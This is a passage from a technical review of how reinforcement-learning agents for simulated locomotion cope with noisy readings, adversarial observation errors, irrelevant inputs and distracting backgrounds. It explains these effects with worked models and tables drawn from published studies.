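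Stone and colleagues call the blind baseline an estimate of the lower bound, but an agent with misleading input can do worse than a blind one. With still distractions at the medium setting, their three SAC-based agents scored 24 to 26 on walker-walk, below the roughly 40 that random actions earned in the DMC-VB recordings. The baseline also depends on the network. An agent with memory could count steps and time a gait, so its blind score might be higher.

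### The denoising factor

Returns show whether an agent copes with noise, but not whether its encoder filters the noise out. Luo and colleagues measure the filtering directly with a score they call the denoising factor. It compares the distance between the encoder's representations of observations that differ only in noise to the distance between its representations of unrelated observations.

The calculation starts with an observation x that the agent encounters while following its own policy, for example a walker in mid-stride in front of a street scene. Luo and colleagues call this the anchor. A positive example x₊ shows the walker in exactly the same posture in front of a different video frame. A negative example x₋ is another observation drawn independently from the agent's experience, so both the posture and the background usually differ. With φ for the encoder and d for the distance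 between two representations, the scores are

Pos = average of d(φ(x), φ(x₊)),

Neg = average of d(φ(x), φ(x₋)),

denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

In their experiments, Luo and colleagues use straight-line distance and draw 16 positive and 16 negative examples for each anchor. If the average negative distance is 2.0 and the average positive distance is 0.5, the denoising factor is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. In this example, changing the background moves the representation a quarter as far, on average, as switching to an unrelated observation. Doubling every distance leaves the factor unchanged, so an encoder can't improve it by producing larger numbers.

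A perfect encoder scores 1, because its positive distance is zero. An agent trained on pure noise would score about 0, because its observations contain no information about posture, so positive and negative examples are equally unrelated to the anchor. The denoising factor therefore identifies an agent that looks robust only because its return curve is flat. Scores can in theory go down to −1, but with straight-line distance and noise that is independent of the state, the average positive distance can't exceed the average negative distance, so in practice 0 is close to the bottom of the scale.

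The score uses negative examples because an encoder could otherwise do well by discarding everything. An encoder that gave every observation the same representation would have a positive distance of zero, but its negative distance would also be zero, so its score would be undefined instead of perfect. Negative examples don't catch every encoder that discards necessary information, however. One that kept only the height of the torso and discarded the legs would score 1, although no controller could walk well with it.

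The score also depends on the policy, because the anchors come from states the agent visits. Luo and colleagues chose this deliberately, since an agent doesn't need to filter noise in situations it never meets. But two agents' scores then describe different sets of postures, so comparing the scores isn't rigorous.

Luo and colleagues warn that a policy that keeps returning to similar states under varying noise can inflate its score considerably. This is probably because an encoder trained on one posture against hundreds of backgrounds learns to filter them out for that posture, which reduces the positive distance. But similar postures also bring the negative examples closer to the anchor, which lowers the score. If the negative distance in the worked example fell from 2.0 to 1.0 while the positive distance stayed at 0.5, the score would drop from 0.6 to 0.33. To compare training methods fairly,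 Luo and colleagues run a separate experiment in which the same kind of SAC agent collects the data for every encoder.

Finally, calculating the score requires access to the true state. A simulator can draw the same posture in front of any background, but a real robot would have to return to exactly the same posture and joint velocities each time its surroundings changed. Outside a simulator, researchers can therefore test most robots only with behavioural checks, such as covering the camera or pushing the body.

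## How quickly do agents fail when their state readings are noisy?

Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can cost a simulated runner most of its return. *Robust Gymnasium* tested this on HalfCheetah with a PPO agent that had trained on exact readings. In a separate test, the software left the readings alone and added Gaussian errors to the agent's actions. *Robust Gymnasium* presents the results as curves, and Wibowo and colleagues give the returns as numbers:

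| σ | Return, noisy readings | Relative loss | Return, noisy actions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | – | 5,751 | – |
| 0.10 | 901 | 84% | 3,790 | 34% |
| 0.15 | 616 | 89% | 3,072 | 47% |

Nearly all of the damage from noisy readings happens before σ reaches 0.10. The score falls by 4,850 points up to that level, but by only 285 more between 0.10 and 0.15, mainly because so little of it remains. The half-point is therefore below 0.10, while for noisy actions it is just above 0.15. The open-loop oscillators of Raffin and colleagues scored 2,400 on HalfCheetah by repeating a fixed gait. If the two setups are comparable, an agent with slightly wrong readings does much worse than a controller that uses no readings at all.

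### Why equal σ is not equal severity

Wibowo and colleagues caution that noise with the same standard deviation may not be an equally strong disturbance in motors and sensors, so the comparison does not necessarily show that agents tolerate noisy motors better than noisy sensors.

HalfCheetah's six actions all range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 is 5% of the range for each. Its 17 state readings mix joint angles with velocities, so they have no common scale.

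Errors in the readings also combine, because each action depends on all 17 readings. Suppose an action changes by 1 when any one reading changes by 1. Independent errors with σ = 0.1 in all 17 readings then produce an error in that action with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √17, or about 0.41. In this example, noise of 0.1 in the readings has the same effect as noise of 0.41 in the actions. A network that is more sensitive to its readings would amplify the errors further.

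Rescaling the readings to a common spread removes differences in units, but the limit on error still has to suit the body. In the adversarial training setup that Chen and colleagues use, the largest permitted error in the rescaled readings is 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, which has two legs and can topple.

### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong position

A model with one reading and one action shows how sensor noise moves a body that has perfectly good motors. Let x be the body's displacement from where it should be, and let the controller push against the displacement it measures:

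x′ = ax + bu, with u = −k(x + ε).

Here a is the share of the displacement that carries over to the next step, b is the strength of the action, k is how strongly the controller reacts, and ε is a fresh error with standard deviation σ. Substituting the action into the first equation gives

x′ = (a − bk)x − bkε.

The controller shrinks the true displacement but also injects the sensor error into the body's motion. After many steps, the two effects balance. If V is the variance of x at that point, it must satisfy V = (a − bk)²V + (bk)²σ², so

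V = (bk)²σ² / (1 − (a − bk)²).

With a = b = 1, the state's variance settles at 0.33σ² under a gentle controller with k = 0.5 and at 0.82σ² under a strong one with k = 0.9. The typical displacements are 0.58σ and 0.90σ. The strong controller's actions also vary about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.21σ instead of 0.58σ.

Without noise, the strong controller does better instead, removing 90% of a displacement in one step while the gentle one removes only half. Training on exact readings therefore encourages an agent to learn strong reactions, which make it vulnerable when the readings become noisy.

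A method that discourages unnecessary reactions should then help, and You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks. Total correlation measures how much a set of variables have in common:

C(x₁; …; xₙ) = E[ log ( p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) ) ].

Total correlation is the amount of information saved by encoding variables together instead of one at a time. It is high for an episode's states and actions when the movement is regular, as in a steady gait. You et al. can't calculate it directly, so they train two models, one to predict the agent's next internal representation from its history and another to predict its next action. The agent receives a bonus on top of the task reward when these predictions are good. This pushes it towards open-loop behaviour but still allows it to react when reacting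 helps.

The agents trained without noise and were then tested with Gaussian errors in their readings, with σ from 0.02 to 0.1. The new method had the highest average score under noise across the eight tasks, with 20 training seeds each. Part of that advantage existed before any noise was added, since its clean returns average about 833, against 757 for SAC, the algorithm it builds on. The scores under noise don't adjust for this difference because they are not measured as losses relative to each method's clean returns.

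Two tasks that You and colleagues examine separately are more informative. On walker-stand, the clean returns are almost equal, at 983 for the new method and 985 for SAC, and the new method does better under noise. Requiring more regularity there also made the new method more tolerant of noise without reducing its clean return. On cheetah-run, the new method has the higher clean return, 874 to 811, but the two do about equally well under noise. Regular movement seems to protect against sensor noise on some tasks, but the average over all eight makes the benefit look more general than it is.

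### From a wobble to a fall

In the one-reading model, doubling the noise doubles the typical displacement. Returns often fall much more abruptly than that because many tasks have a point of no return. To include one, suppose that the body falls whenever x goes beyond 1 in either direction, that the strong controller (k = 0.9) is in charge, and that each step before a fall earns one point, up to 1,000:

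| σ | Typical displacement | Chance of a fall in 1,000 steps | Average return if a fall ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | About 1 in 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 20% | About 890 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 99.7% | About 175 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Nearly 100% | About 37 |

The wobble grows by the same amount in each row, but the return collapses between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4. A single unusually large displacement in 1,000 steps is enough to cause a fall, and the probability of one rises extremely fast with σ. The gentle controller would fall in fewer than 2% of episodes at σ = 0.4. A small difference in how strongly two agents react can determine which one falls at a given noise level.

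How much reward an agent loses by falling depends on the rules of the task. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, and the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. Episodes in the Control Suite continue to the last step, so a fallen walker could in principle get up again. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early either, so its 84% loss must come from noisy actions making it run worse.

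*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports such cliffs on cart-pole, a task in which a sliding cart has to keep a pole upright. The experiments used safe-control-gym, an open-source benchmark that can disturb the readings, the actions or the physics. With some disturbances, an agent's score stayed close to ideal as the disturbance grew, then dropped steeply once the agent could no longer stabilise the pole. The score is the average reward per step completed, so it leaves out most of the reward lost when an episode ends early. A score based on total reward would probably have dropped even more steeply.

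### Do small errors grow by themselves?

The one-reading model assumes that the controller shrinks any displacement. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this assumption fails for walking bodies under trained controllers. They ran the walker several times from starting postures that differed only in torso angle, by 5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees. The physics and the SAC policy were deterministic, yet after about 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged, and their total rewards differed considerably.

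This sensitivity to tiny differences is the hallmark of chaos, and the maximal Lyapunov exponent measures it:

λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| ).

Here s and ŝ are two runs that start almost identically, and the limit takes the initial difference to zero and time to infinity. A negative exponent means the runs converge, and a positive one means they separate exponentially. If the runs separate but stay within a bounded region, as the strides of a walking body do, the system is chaotic.

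Young and Pugeault measured the exponent for three algorithms on seven Control Suite tasks. SAC and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, were stable on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks. All three algorithms were chaotic on the four walker and cheetah tasks. With no controller, the exponent was zero, so the chaos comes from the trained policies and not from the simulated bodies alone. For Dreamer V3, which learns a predictive model of its environment, the exponent on walker-walk was 0.161 per step. At that rate, a small difference doubles about every 4.3 steps and grows more than 3,000-fold in 50 steps.

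A chaotic agent can still earn a high return, because two walkers whose strides have drifted apart may both be walking well. The same Dreamer agent scored 949 on walker-walk. The practical concern is that the average can hide bad episodes. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a single initial disturbance, some runs of a generally successful SAC agent earned far less than others.

The researchers then trained Dreamer to be less chaotic. Its internal model predicts three possible futures from each situation, and a penalty discourages actions that make those predictions differ. The agents trained without noise and were tested with Gaussian noise of σ up to 1. Returns under noise improved on four of six tasks and stayed about the same on the other two, walker-stand and cheetah-run.

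It is less clear that lower exponents caused the improvement. On walker-stand, the exponent fell most, from 0.169 to 0.065, but returns under noise did not improve. On cartpole-swingup, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, and returns under noise improved anyway. (The clean return there also rose, from 781 to 866, which may account for some of the gain.)

The one-reading model gives a reason to expect this mismatch. The difference between two runs is multiplied by |a − bk| at every step, so the exponent is ln |a − bk|, which is −0.69 for the gentle controller and −2.30 for the strong one. The strong controller is much more stable by this measure, but sensor noise harms it more. The exponent measures how fast an existing displacement grows or shrinks, while the damage from noisy readings also depends on how much displacement the controller creates by reacting to them.

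### Errors that do not cancel

All of the tests so far draw a new error at every step. A badly calibrated sensor instead repeats the same error, which is worse in the model. If the reading is always too high by c, with a = b = 1, the controller settles where its measurement is zero, which is a true displacement of −c, whatever its reaction strength. Independent errors of the same typical size would displace the gentle controller by only 0.58c and the strong one by 0.90c.

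Memory widens the gap, since averaging nine readings of an unchanging quantity reduces independent errors to a third but leaves the whole offset.

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on a robot hand that fits one object into another, such as a plunger into a syringe. The policy receives the hand's 22 joint angles and camera-based estimates of each part's position and orientation. The fingers often block the camera's view, so Pei and colleagues added random errors to these estimates during training, with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis. The policy has memory and can combine evidence from many steps.

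Pei and colleagues tested the policy in simulation with independent Gaussian errors of increasing size, and then with a constant offset added to them. Such offsets arise in practice when the camera's position or settings differ slightly from those in the simulator. Performance stayed above 60% with independent errors of 3 cm, three times the training level. With larger offsets on the syringe task, however, the policy did worse than one that received only the joint angles, because it kept acting on estimates that were consistently wrong. The difference is partly due to training, since the policy had been trained with random errors, which are more like the independent errors than the offsets.

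Glossop and colleagues found a similar pattern on cart-pole with agents that had trained without disturbances. They compared several shapes of error in the readings:

- White noise, which is independent at each step, did little damage to any of the four algorithms they tested.
- A step, which is an offset that starts early and lasts for the rest of the episode, did much more damage, even at low magnitudes.
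- An impulse, which is an error lasting only two steps, had almost no effect even when it was very large.
- Sawtooth and triangle waves, which rise and fall repeatedly, quickly reduced the score to zero.

The size of an error does not predict the damage on its own. A huge error that lasts two steps gives the pole little time to move, whereas a smaller error that persists keeps pushing it the same way until it falls. The mild effect of white noise on the pole task contrasts with the collapse on HalfCheetah, but the two tasks differ in too many ways, including the scale of their readings, to attribute the contrast to any one difference.

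Even occasional errors can do harm. In *Robust Gymnasium*, noise with σ = 0.15 in Ant's state readings reduced the return more when it occurred every 50 steps than every 100 steps.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

An error can do more damage if something chooses it with the agent's policy in mind. The standard description is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. At each step, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false one ŝ from a permitted set around it, for example

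|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ e for every reading i.

The agent chooses its action from the noisy reading ŝ, while the simulator computes the next state from the true state s. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so a fair comparison uses random errors drawn uniformly from the same bounded set.

Attacks search for the worst error in several ways. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) uses one attack that searches for the false state with the lowest estimated value and another that searches for the false state that most changes the agent's action probabilities. A third kind of attack uses a second reinforcement learning agent, whose reward is the victim's loss.

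*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares such attacks on HalfCheetah with a limit of 0.15. Both agents below had trained specifically to resist errors in their readings:

| Errors in the readings | Robust-PPO's return | Robust-SAC's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,613 | 6,350 |
| Uniform random | 5,510 | 6,127 |
| Those that change the policy most | 4,886 | 5,837 |
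| Strongest of all attacks tested | 2,839 | 2,026 |

Random errors reduced these agents' returns by 2% and 4%, while the strongest attack reduced them by 49% and 68%, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to the worst case. Robust-SAC does better than Robust-PPO in the first three rows and worse in the last, but Robust-PPO's result there varies so much (±1,492) that the reversal is uncertain.

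The large gap between the last two rows shows that a false reading that changes the action a great deal does not necessarily do much harm. The strongest attack on both agents was a trained adversary, which can learn how errors build up over many steps. In the one-reading model, the worst an adversary with limit e can do is shift every reading by e in the same direction. For any k between 0 and 1, this constant offset moves the body towards a displacement of e, whereas uniform random errors produce a typical displacement of 0.33e at k = 0.5 and 0.52e at k = 0.9. For a walking body, the most harmful error probably changes during the stride.

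*Robust Gymnasium* also used a large language model as the adversary. Given the current state and reward, the model returned a falsified state, and PPO's return on Ant dropped further than with uniform noise from the same range. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate random errors from chosen ones, because the range was 0.2 to 0.8, so the random errors averaged 0.5 and acted partly as an offset.

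A common defence is to penalise policies that react sharply to small changes in their readings. During training, the algorithm adds a smoothness penalty to its usual loss:

λ · E[ max over ŝ of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) ].

The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities change when the agent receives ŝ instead of s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the controller in the one-reading model, suppose that its action varies randomly around −kx with standard deviation η. The penalty for an error of size e is then

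k²e² / (2η²).

The penalty is more than three times as large at k = 0.9 as at k = 0.5, so it favours the gentle controller. But if λ is too large, k shrinks towards zero and the controller stops correcting real displacements. The right λ depends on the task; Chen and colleagues used 0.3 for Hopper and Walker2d and 0.03 for HalfCheetah. Their algorithm searches for the worst ŝ in only two steps, so the penalty may miss the most harmful errors.

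### Does training with noise help?

In principle, it should. To see why, let random pushes with standard deviation ω also move the body in the one-reading model, so that it always has something to correct. The variance becomes

V = (k²σ² + ω²) / (1 − (1 − k)²).

With exact readings, the best reaction strength is k = 1, which leaves a variance of ω². If the sensors then become as noisy as the pushes (σ = ω) and k stays at 1, the variance doubles to 2ω². An agent trained under that noise could learn the best k for it, about 0.62, and would have a variance of 1.62ω².

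Regardless of the model, an agent trained with noise could learn any policy that an agent with the same network learns from exact readings. The best policy it could learn is therefore at least as good in noise as any policy learned from exact readings. If agents trained with noise do worse in that noise than agents trained without it, their training must have failed to find a better policy.

Published experimental results conflict. On HalfCheetah, *Robust Gymnasium* compared PPO agents trained with noise against agents that encountered it only during testing. Both groups performed worse as the noise increased, but the agents trained without noise declined more. In the experiment by Raffin and colleagues, SAC agents trained with noise on a single sensor also did well.

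Glossop and colleagues found the opposite on cart-pole, where agents trained with little or no noise almost always did better, even in tests with more noise. They trained agents for a million steps at several levels of white noise and tested each at several levels. Some agents used PPO, and others used RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries. When the noise was in the readings, scores fell to nearly zero as soon as the training included noise.

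Glossop and colleagues checked whether the agents simply needed more time. Training for up to two million steps did not help, but they tested this only for disturbances of the physics, which leaves open whether agents with noisy readings would eventually have recovered. They suggest that the agents failed to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in the network's plasticity, which is its ability to keep learning from new data. A network that fits an agent's earliest experience too closely may later be unable to change, and that experience comes from a poor policy. Noise could make this worse, because the network would also fit the random errors in its first readings.

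To measure plasticity, they add random offsets to the network's current outputs and train it briefly to match the results. If L₀ is the error before this training and L₁ the error after it, then

plasticity = (L₀ − L₁) / L₀.

A network that removes all of the error scores 1, and one that can't learn the task at all scores 0.

One study trained SAC agents on three Control Suite tasks with additive noise in their state readings. On quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, even mild noise greatly reduced the final return. At σ = 0.05 on quadruped-run, the critic's estimates of future reward grew uncontrollably, and training did not recover. Most of the agents that did no better than random actions there had also lost nearly all their plasticity. On the easier walker-run, the noise preserved plasticity, perhaps by preventing the agent from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

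If noise damages the learning process, resetting the networks should help, although it can't restore information that the noise has destroyed. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset the networks to random values every 200,000 steps but kept the stored experience, so that each new network could learn from all of it at once. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew with the noise in the readings. On humanoid-walk at σ = 0.05, however, agents with and without resets ended up with similar returns.

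Bordne and Biedenkapp write that they confirm the finding of Glossop and colleagues, but their main experiment tests something different. It compares agents trained and evaluated at different noise levels, whose returns would fall as the noise grew even if training with noise helped. Testing the claim requires comparing these agents with agents trained without noise and evaluated under the same noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp's results do support the possibility that agents failed on cart-pole because noise disrupted learning itself.

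The choice of algorithm may also matter. Most critics estimate only the average return, while distributional agents estimate the whole range of returns that might follow an action. Ke Sun and colleagues reported in 2021 that distributional agents coped better with noisy readings during training, and argued that the agents' loss function keeps network updates from becoming too large.

In additional cart-pole experiments, Glossop and colleagues tested two distributional agents, WCPG and RAAC, with noise in both the readings and the actions. They measured the typical distance from the target state, so lower scores are better. WCPG scored between 0.32 and 0.65, depending on its settings, while PPO scored 2.1. RAAC scored 5.9 or higher, and it had not learned to stabilise the pole reliably even without noise.

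WCPG's success is hard to attribute to its cautious objective, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Its best result came from the setting that Glossop and colleagues say is equivalent to optimising the ordinary average. WCPG also builds on SAC, so it differs from PPO in its underlying algorithm as well as its objective.

Varying the cart and pole during training also helped on cart-pole. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO agents without sensor noise, but with a different pole length, pole mass and cart mass in each environment. Under noisy readings and actions, the widest range of variation reduced the typical distance from 2.5, for ordinary PPO, to 0.35. The 2.5 had a spread of ±6.0, which suggests that a few complete failures raised the average. Training on varied carts and poles may have prevented those failures by teaching the agent a less finely tuned way to balance the pole.

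## What happens when irrelevant numbers are added to the state?

Random numbers appended to exact readings don't hide any of the state, so they can harm an agent only by affecting what it learns. The main evidence on whether agents learn to ignore these numbers comes from the state-based half of Luo and colleagues' study.

### Seven methods on 20 tasks

Luo and colleagues appended m Gaussian random numbers, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the readings at every step in 20 Control Suite tasks. In one sweep, they kept m at 32 and set σ to 0.2, 1, 2, 4 or 8. In the other, they kept σ at 1 and set m to 2, 16, 32, 64 or 128. These are same-noise tests, with 12 training seeds per setting.

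The seven methods are SAC and six others that build on it. DeepMDP also trains the agent to predict the reward and its own next internal representation. The other five (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) learn a behavioural metric, a distance under which two observations are close if they lead to similar rewards and futures. In its exact form, such a metric puts two observations of the same posture at distance zero, whatever random numbers come with them. The five methods only approximate it, and most add other objectives.

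These are the average returns over the 20 tasks at the two ends of each sweep, calculated from the per-task results:

| Method | σ = 0.2 (32 numbers) | σ = 8 (32 numbers) | 2 numbers (σ = 1) | 128 numbers (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 683 | 502 | 701 | 568 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 668 | 613 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 446 | 328 |
| DBC-normed | 658 | 642 | 663 | 651 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 628 | 530 |
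| RAP | 572 | 469 | 559 | 496 |
| SimSR | 834 | 843 | 821 | 846 |

SAC's average return falls by 27% when the noise becomes 40 times stronger, dropping gradually from 683 to 653, 638, 555 and 502 as σ rises. It falls by 19% when there are 64 times as many random numbers. Luo and colleagues call these drops moderate. SimSR, which uses self-prediction and normalises its representation, loses nothing on average. It must still be using its readings, because it averages above 800 on these tasks and no agent could do that while ignoring them.

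The percentages probably understate the effect of the noise. The sweeps include no runs without random numbers, so the baseline is the return under the mildest noise.

The number of extra inputs seems to matter separately from the total amount of noise. Adding 32 random numbers with σ = 2 gives the same total variance (128) as adding 128 with σ = 1, but SAC averages 638 with 32 numbers and 568 with 128, and DeepMDP averages 645 and 613. One possible reason is that SAC trains repeatedly on stored experience, and more random numbers make it more likely that some of them correlate with the rewards in that experience by chance.

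### Where the losses occur

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | SAC, σ = 0.2 | SAC, σ = 8 | SimSR, σ = 0.2 | SimSR, σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 947 | 920 | 962 | 967 |
| cheetah-run | 674 | 579 | 859 | 866 |
| cartpole-swingup | 867 | 858 | 877 | 879 |
| cartpole-swingup-sparse | 824 | 0 | 836 | 844 |
| finger-spin | 951 | 226 | 981 | 849 |
| finger-turn-hard | 775 | 178 | 881 | 885 |

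The two cartpole rows are the most informative because they use the same cart, pole and noise but different rewards. In the ordinary version, the reward rises gradually as the pole swings up. The sparse version gives no reward until the pole is almost upright, and the noise reduces SAC's score from 824 to zero.

SAC seems to fail because it struggles to find the reward for the first time. An untrained network turns random inputs into pushes that change direction from step to step, and such pushes rarely swing a pole up. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the difference between the three cartpole tasks. In cartpole-balance-sparse, where the pole starts near the upright position, SAC still scores 985 at σ = 8, so a sparse reward alone doesn't cause the failure. The noise doesn't make the sparse swing-up task unlearnable either, since SimSR succeeds on it.

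SimSR's slight gain in the average comes mostly from one task, reacher-hard, where its return rises from 651 to 951 as σ grows and from 592 to 945 as the number of random inputs grows. Without that task, its average would fall from 843 to 838 as σ grows. Because the return on reacher-hard rises in both sweeps, the noise may have helped on that task, perhaps by making the agent explore more.

The share of noise in the input is a poor guide to difficulty. An earlier paper, *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that SAC fails to learn a decent policy on MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym when 90% of the input features are noise. But in the tests by Luo and colleagues, SAC scored 854 on cartpole-swingup with 128 random numbers added to the task's five true readings, which made about 96% of the input irrelevant.

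### Mixing the noise into the readings

In these sweeps, every input is either entirely useful or entirely useless. Random projection mixes them all with the invertible matrix A, so each number the agent receives combines useful and useless inputs. Luo and colleagues took the idea from data encryption and fill A with random Gaussian entries. According to the slides of their talk, *Understanding Effectiveness of Learning Behavioral Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each run uses a single matrix, so the agent has all of training to learn how to undo it.

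The smallest example has one true reading s and one random number ξ. The agent receives two mixtures of them:

x₁ = s + ξ

x₂ = s − ξ

Suppose that s = 0.3 and ξ = 5. The agent then receives 5.3 and −4.7, neither of which looks anything like 0.3. If ξ is −2 at the next step and s has not changed, the inputs become −1.7 and 2.3. In both cases, adding the inputs and halving the sum gives the true reading:

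s = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 = 0.3.

The noise cancels exactly, however large it is. Half the difference, (x₁ − x₂)/2, gives ξ, so the mixing loses no information. With 24 readings and 32 random numbers, the agent can recover each reading in the same way, but it needs a weighted sum of all 56 inputs.

Luo and colleagues tested this variant on six tasks, from the easy cartpole-balance to the very hard hopper-hop, with 32 random numbers and the same five values of σ. Returns dropped sharply for all seven methods as σ grew, although DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the rest. The results appear only as curves, so exact losses are not available.

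The mixing must account for most of the additional difficulty, because the agents score higher on the same six tasks without it. With 32 unmixed random numbers at σ = 8, SAC averages 546, SimSR 772 and DeepMDP 790. The agents in both tests had layer normalisation, which rescales the encoder's output and helps most of the methods.

### Why unmixing is harder than ignoring

Luo and colleagues point out that the projection mixes the state with the noise, but they don't test why this makes learning harder. Any fuller explanation is inference, though theory rules out some explanations.

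Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, studied a simplified learner that uses linear maps instead of a neural network. They proved that mixing the observations with an invertible matrix doesn't change the solutions value learning can converge to, apart from a change of coordinates. But real training moves in steps of finite size, and the matrix changes how well those steps work. If the result carries over to deep networks, mixing leaves equally good solutions available but makes them harder to reach.

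The two-number example shows what training has to achieve. Suppose that the first layer tries to recover s with weights w₁ and w₂:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)s + (w₁ − w₂)ξ.

The noise disappears only if the two weights are equal. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the output is s + 0.1ξ, which has an error of 0.02 at σ = 0.2 and 0.8 at σ = 8. If s and ξ were separate inputs, a weight of 0.1 on ξ would cause the same error. Mixed and separate inputs therefore require equally precise weights, so the difference between them must come from how training reaches that precision.

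One likely cause is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The agents use Adam, which sets the step size for each weight according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been. With separate inputs, Adam can take small steps on the weight for ξ without slowing down the weight for s. After mixing at σ = 8, both inputs consist mostly of ξ, so both weights have large, erratic gradients and neither weight applies to s alone. This would also explain why the damage grows with σ.

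The matrix itself may also make learning harder. In the two-number example, it stretches every direction equally, so plain gradient descent with an adjusted step size would learn as well from the mixed inputs as from separate ones. A random 56-by-56 matrix stretches directions far less evenly, typically stretching some about 200 times as much as others if its entries are centred on zero. Any part of the walker's state that lies along a weakly stretched direction becomes a faint signal, which the network can recover only with very large weights.

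Repeating the experiment with a pure rotation in place of A would separate these two explanations. A rotation mixes all the inputs but stretches nothing, so any remaining loss would probably come from the optimiser.

### The difference from additive noise

Without x₂, the example becomes a case of additive noise. The agent has only s + ξ, and no encoder can determine whether a reading of 5.3 is 0.3 plus an error of 5 or 1.3 plus an error of 4. If s has a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 8, more than 99% of the original uncertainty about s remains, according to the formula for additive noise, whereas none remains when the agent has both inputs.

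The mixed inputs help much more than a second sensor would, because their errors are equal and opposite and so cancel completely. If two sensors measure s with independent errors at σ = 8, averaging them still leaves over 98% of the uncertainty.

A better learning method could therefore in principle recover all the performance lost under random projection, but some of the performance lost under additive noise may be unrecoverable.

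### What these tests leave out

All of these agents trained with the same noise they were tested on. Testing agents trained without noise would take some care, because a network built for 24 inputs can't accept 56. The experimenters could include the extra inputs from the start, hold them at zero during training, and add the noise only in the test. But an input that is always zero produces no gradient for its first-layer weights, so those weights would keep their random starting values. Strong noise would then enter the network through untrained weights, and the agent would probably fail, even if it could have learned to ignore the noise by training with it.

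Changing the noise strength between training and testing could also cause problems. Suppose training at σ = 1 leaves a weight of 0.05 on each of 32 random inputs. These inputs together add an error of about 0.28 to whatever the network is computing, which may be tolerable. At σ = 8, the same weights add an error of about 2.3.

Another limit is that every method uses SAC as its base, and Luo and colleagues leave other base algorithms to future work. PPO, for example, discards its experience soon after using it, so it has less opportunity to memorise accidental matches between random numbers and rewards. Luo and colleagues also took their main training settings from image-based tasks, which may have held back some of the state-based agents.

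The independence of the noise probably matters most. A number drawn anew at every step can't predict anything, so any apparent connection with the reward fades as the agent gathers data. Irrelevant inputs in a real robot may be harder to learn to ignore. A battery gauge or a clock changes steadily while the robot works, so its reading can appear to be linked to the robot's progress.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, tested irrelevant inputs of this more deceptive kind. Some imitate the statistics of true readings, and others drift over the episode in a way that correlates with the reward. The true readings remain exact. Liu and colleagues also trained SAC on the relevant inputs alone, which supplies the clean baseline that the other study lacks. These are SAC's average returns over five seeds:

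| Task | Relevant inputs only | 6 irrelevant inputs | 50 irrelevant inputs | 100 irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |
| cheetah-run | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| reacher-hard | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |

With 100 irrelevant inputs, SAC loses 87% of its return on cheetah-run and 99% on reacher-hard. With 128 independent Gaussian numbers, Luo and colleagues measured 577 and 693 on the same two tasks. The training settings of the two studies may differ, but the gap is so wide that the structure of the irrelevant inputs is probably a large part of the reason. (The apparent gains on walker-walk are within the variation between seeds.)

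Liu and colleagues recover most of the lost performance by identifying which inputs the agent can influence. Before training, they run 80 short episodes with a simple hand-made policy and 80 with random actions, 32,000 steps in total, and compare how much each input moves in the two sets. An input that moves differently when the actions change must depend on them. Inputs the agent can't affect, such as a clock, move the same way in both sets. SAC then trains only on the inputs that respond to the actions. With 100 irrelevant inputs present, it scores 436 on cheetah-run and 907 on reacher-hard.

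This remedy requires the irrelevant numbers to have their own inputs. Under random projection, nearly every input contains some of the true state and therefore responds to the agent's actions. The test would keep all of these inputs, and the agent would still have to learn to separate the true state from the irrelevant numbers.

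## Why do agents trained on clean images fail in front of a new background?

Agents that train with irrelevant numbers in their input can learn to ignore them. A pixel-based agent that trains only in front of one plain sky never has to learn to ignore a changing background. Its return often collapses when a street scene appears behind the robot during testing, even though the robot is just as visible and the physics is the same.

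### How much change it takes

Stone and colleagues measured this in 2021. They trained six methods on six undisturbed Control Suite tasks, froze the networks, and then added one disturbance at a time on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale has a different meaning for each disturbance:

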